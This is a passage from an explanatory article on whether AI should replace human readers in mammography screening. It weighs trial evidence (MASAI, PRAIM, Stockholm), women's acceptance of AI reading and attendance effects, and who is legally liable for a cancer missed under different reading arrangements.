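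In a statement on regulation, *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the Royal College of Radiologists also joined medical physicists and radiographers in insisting that AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise". This would rule out AI-only reading, but it is less clear whether it rules out an AI second reader, since an expert would still read every mammogram and others would arbitrate disagreements.

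Some researchers think there is already enough evidence to replace one human reader with AI. Alexander Katalinic, a leader of Germany's PRAIM study, told AuntMinnieEurope that PRAIM and MASAI justify giving up human double reading when AI is used. MASAI supports this except for women with the highest AI scores, while PRAIM supports it only indirectly because it kept both human readers.

Christiane Kuhl, president-elect of the European Society of Breast Imaging (not the Kühl of the Danish study), goes further. In the same article, sponsored by the equipment maker Hologic, she argues that autonomous AI should replace radiologists "altogether" in reading screening mammograms. Radiologists would see only the women the AI had flagged. Her main reasons are that algorithms do not get tired or bored, and that AI already outperforms radiologists as a second reader.

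The second claim is too strong. In the London experiment, an AI second reader was about as good as a human one after arbitration, and other studies found it slightly better or slightly worse. Even a better second reader might not be good enough to read alone. The closest test of Kuhl's proposal is the AI-only result from Stockholm, but the panel there also had two radiologists' opinions.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, concludes that the MASAI trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening. It also suggests that finding most of the additional cancers was a benefit and not overdiagnosis, because they were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Those features are encouraging, but harmless cancers often have them too.

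### What women would accept

In the Australian survey by Pearce and colleagues, AI alone was the least popular option, well behind one specialist with AI. Participants were choosing between imaginary programmes, so their answers do not show how many would stop attending if a real service changed how it reads mammograms.

Very few women opted out of MASAI, which suggests that few object strongly to AI when a radiologist also reads every mammogram. The low opt-out rate is weaker evidence of how women would feel about AI reading alone, because the trial did not offer that.

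Attendance could matter more than small differences in accuracy. Hill and Roadevin estimated that AI-only reading would prevent ten breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women invited, assuming attendance stayed the same. They cite an English estimate that attending screening lowers the risk of dying from breast cancer by 21%. If 78% of invited women attend, losing about 2,600 women, or 3% of those attending, would cancel out that benefit. The calculation is rough, but it shows that a programme should find out what women think before it removes the last human reader.

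### Liability for a missed cancer

When two human readers miss a cancer, each has recorded a decision that their service can be asked to justify, but if AI replaces one of them, nobody has personally made the second decision. The review *Transforming Breast Imaging* lists legal responsibility for AI-assisted diagnosis among the issues that affect whether services can use AI routinely. Who is legally responsible for a missed cancer will differ between countries and probably depends on how it was missed.

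If the AI flags a cancer and arbitrators dismiss it, as they often did in the London experiment, people make the final decision, much as they do when they overrule a colleague. A record of their reasons would help show whether the decision was reasonable at the time. The European society's advice that radiologists need not explain why they overrule AI would therefore be a poor fit for AI used as an independent reader.

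If the AI and the human reader both miss a cancer, the human is responsible for only one of the two readings. A missed cancer is not proof of negligence, since many tumours are visible only to someone who already knows where they are. For the AI's reading, a woman might have a claim against the service, which chose the product, set its threshold and was supposed to monitor it. She might also have a claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective. A defect could be hard to prove, because a system that finds 90% of cancers misses one in ten even when it works as intended.

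If no person reads the mammogram, only the service and the manufacturer could be held liable for a mistake. A service that used a reading aid without a human reader would probably find it harder to blame the manufacturer, because it would have gone beyond the product's approved purpose. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, which should make claims against manufacturers easier. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it will not apply in England, where EDITH is recruiting.
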